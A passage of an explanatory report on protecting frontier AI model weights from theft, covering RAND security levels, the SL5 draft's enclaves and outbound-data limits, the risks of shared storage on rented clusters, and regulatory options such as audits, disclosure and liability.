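RAND bases its security levels on the attackers that each level can probably stop. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. It requires dedicated devices for storing weights and two independent layers of security. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. It adds isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing where available, and it raises the number of security layers to four. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. It requires eight layers and keeps weights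 on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

Under these benchmarks, a developer should move its weights off shared storage even if it is worried only about criminals and its own staff. A separate building matters only if the developer is also defending against states. RAND does not say which level a particular model needs, and it excludes weights that are already public, since protecting one copy of them achieves nothing.

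The benchmarks draw on interviews with more than 30 experts, who agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. That guess is now old, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the SL5 draft, also puts current best practice below SL5.

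Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models are close to automating AI research. They assume attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main requirements are:

- All development and training takes place on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network.
- Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the models that need the most protection. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and signed, and engineers cannot write and run code in it interactively.
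- Each enclave is in a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.
- The equipment is in a "Red Zone", an area completely enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding against radio signals. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and they escort anyone without the highest clearance.

Even this draft allows a shared building. The same facility can contain "Black Zones", areas with no network path to the protected information, so another customer could rent the next hall as long as the two halls shared no network. The operator's technicians could enter the Red Zone only with the highest clearance or an escort. A well-built hall on a shared site could therefore meet requirements that a company's own building would not meet if it had ordinary doors and an internet connection.

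The draft focuses on requirements that take years to prepare, such as construction and new chip features, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A tenant in an ordinary hall probably could not add them quickly once its model became valuable enough to need them.

### Why does a limit on outgoing data rule out shared storage?

Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even for an undetected thief. They leave each company to set its own limit.

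Suppose the limit is 10 megabits a second and the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, with nothing else using the connection. A thief who used a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice would need about six months.

The limit has to suit the size of the model. At the same speed, a thief could copy out the example company's 140 gigabytes of model weights in 31 hours. If the thief first compressed each weight from 16 bits to four, the copy would take less than eight hours.

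Shared storage would let the thief bypass the slow connection. If the enclave saved its checkpoints on a file system that other tenants' nodes could also use, a thief who got past the file permissions could copy the weights from there. A file system as fast as SAKURA internet's, which runs at 80,000 times the limit, could deliver two terabytes in 20 seconds.

Putting the shared file system on the far side of the slow connection does not work either, because a three-terabyte checkpoint would take almost 28 days to save and the example job saves one every hour. The enclave therefore needs its own checkpoint storage, and the company would have to send full backups to another site on encrypted disks. The slow connection would also be a problem if the company trained one model in several enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be impossible under their rules.

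Text needs much less capacity. Ten megabits a second can carry about 1.25 million characters a second, enough for several thousand people or agents to receive answers at once. The company could reduce the traffic further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Detailed monitoring data would be harder to fit within the limit, so an operator that normally collects figures from every node would have to process most of them inside the enclave.

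RAND found that experts disagreed heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. Whether a limit is practical probably depends on how large the weights are relative to the data that has to leave. A limit would suit a two-terabyte model that mostly produces text, but not a small model that generates video, because a limit high enough for the video would also let the weights out quickly.

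### What do the standards leave open for rented clusters?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a single-owner, single-tenant data centre that trains frontier models. The standards fit even this simplest case poorly. They focus on traffic that enters or leaves the site, but most training traffic stays inside. They also don't cover checkpoints well enough, and they rely on monitoring methods that may not keep up with a training network.

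A company that moves to a dedicated facility therefore still has no ready-made set of rules to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting NIST's controls for high-impact systems, giving the management network the highest level of protection, and treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

On a rented cluster, it is unclear who should carry out each of these recommendations. The operator runs the management network and may be the only one that can see an attack spreading. But the tenant knows which checkpoints matter, and only the tenant can tell whether unusual traffic is part of its training run.

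The hardest decision may be whether to stop a job during a suspected attack. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates this decision even with a single owner. On a shared cluster, one tenant bears that cost while the others benefit from the interruption. If that tenant's contract limits the operator's right to suspend its service, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does, the others may not know how quickly the operator could act to protect them.

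The Foundation for American Innovation leaves other forms of ownership to later work. Until someone does that work, customers and operators have to settle these questions in their contracts.

### What could governments require?

A company deciding whether to give its workload a separate cluster will mainly consider its own possible losses. But if someone stole a model and used it for cyberattacks, many of the victims would have no contract with the developer or the operator. This gap between the company's losses and the public's is the best argument for regulation.

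The most direct rule would require certain workloads to run separately. A regulator can check whether two tenants share a file system more easily than whether its permissions will hold. But the rule would need a threshold for which workloads it covers. Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which of its models need SL5 protection, and if a law did the same, a company could avoid the expense by setting its threshold high. Experts also disagree about which measures would stop a state, so a detailed rule written now might force companies to pay for the wrong ones. A narrower rule, requiring separate storage for the weights of the most dangerous models, would have more support from RAND's benchmarks and cost much less than separate buildings.

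Audits would address the failures for which there is the most evidence. A useful audit would repeat the tests by Nanos and colleagues, unannounced, on machines that paying customers use. Certification could spread the cost of audits across many customers. Another RAND report outlines options for governing frontier AI security, including a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies companies, and self-regulation with government help. But audits can miss flaws that are not yet public, so they protect less well against states than against criminals.

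A third option is to make operators disclose co-tenancy, meaning who or what else is on the cluster. The hospital may not know that it shares a file system with students who have administrator rights. But a public list of tenants would help attackers choose a target, and it seems to conflict with ETSI's advice to hide tenants from one another. An operator could avoid most of this problem by describing the sharing without naming anyone. It could tell the hospital which components it shares, with how many customers, whether any of them has bare-metal access or resells capacity, and when any of this changes. An auditor could check the description against the actual tenant list.

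Liability for leaks would give operators a reason to prevent them without requiring a regulator to choose the method. A law could make operators bear more of the loss than they do under contracts such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI. It could also let outsiders, such as people whose prompts leaked from a company that rented the servers, claim compensation.

Liability works badly when nobody can prove where a leak happened. Stolen weights look the same whether they came from the operator's storage or the developer's own laptop, and the operator may already have deleted its logs. A neocloud with weak finances might also be unable to pay damages. A liability law would therefore probably need to make operators keep records longer and carry insurance.

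### Would dedicated facilities shut out smaller developers?

Strict separation would favour the largest companies. A single team needs 52% more accelerators on its own than in the example pool, and the fixed costs of a secure facility make the difference much larger. If guards, staff vetting and shielded rooms cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that adds $100 per accelerator for a company with 100,000 of them. For the two-team cluster of 341, it adds about $29,000 per accelerator, compared with a yearly rent of about $46,000 at Anthropic's June price. A rule requiring dedicated facilities for all model training could leave frontier development to a few companies that can afford them. It might also push small developers onto badly run machines of their own.

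The objection is weaker against a rule based on how dangerous a model is. Most small developers fine-tune public models or train modest ones, which few states would spend much to steal. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, such as one unusually good at designing pathogens. The company's size would not make the theft of that model less harmful, so exempting small companies would be hard to justify in that case.

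Such a company could rent space in a secure facility that several developers share. Each would have its own enclosed hall, network and storage, and they would split the cost of the guards, staff vetting and outer defences. The SL5 draft's zones seem compatible with this, although the draft does not discuss unrelated developers on one site. Governments could also pay for part of the facility and, in return, require it to reserve some capacity for small developers, much as LUMI does for companies. The Institute for Progress has published a proposal for a national programme to reach SL5, which includes work on secure facilities.
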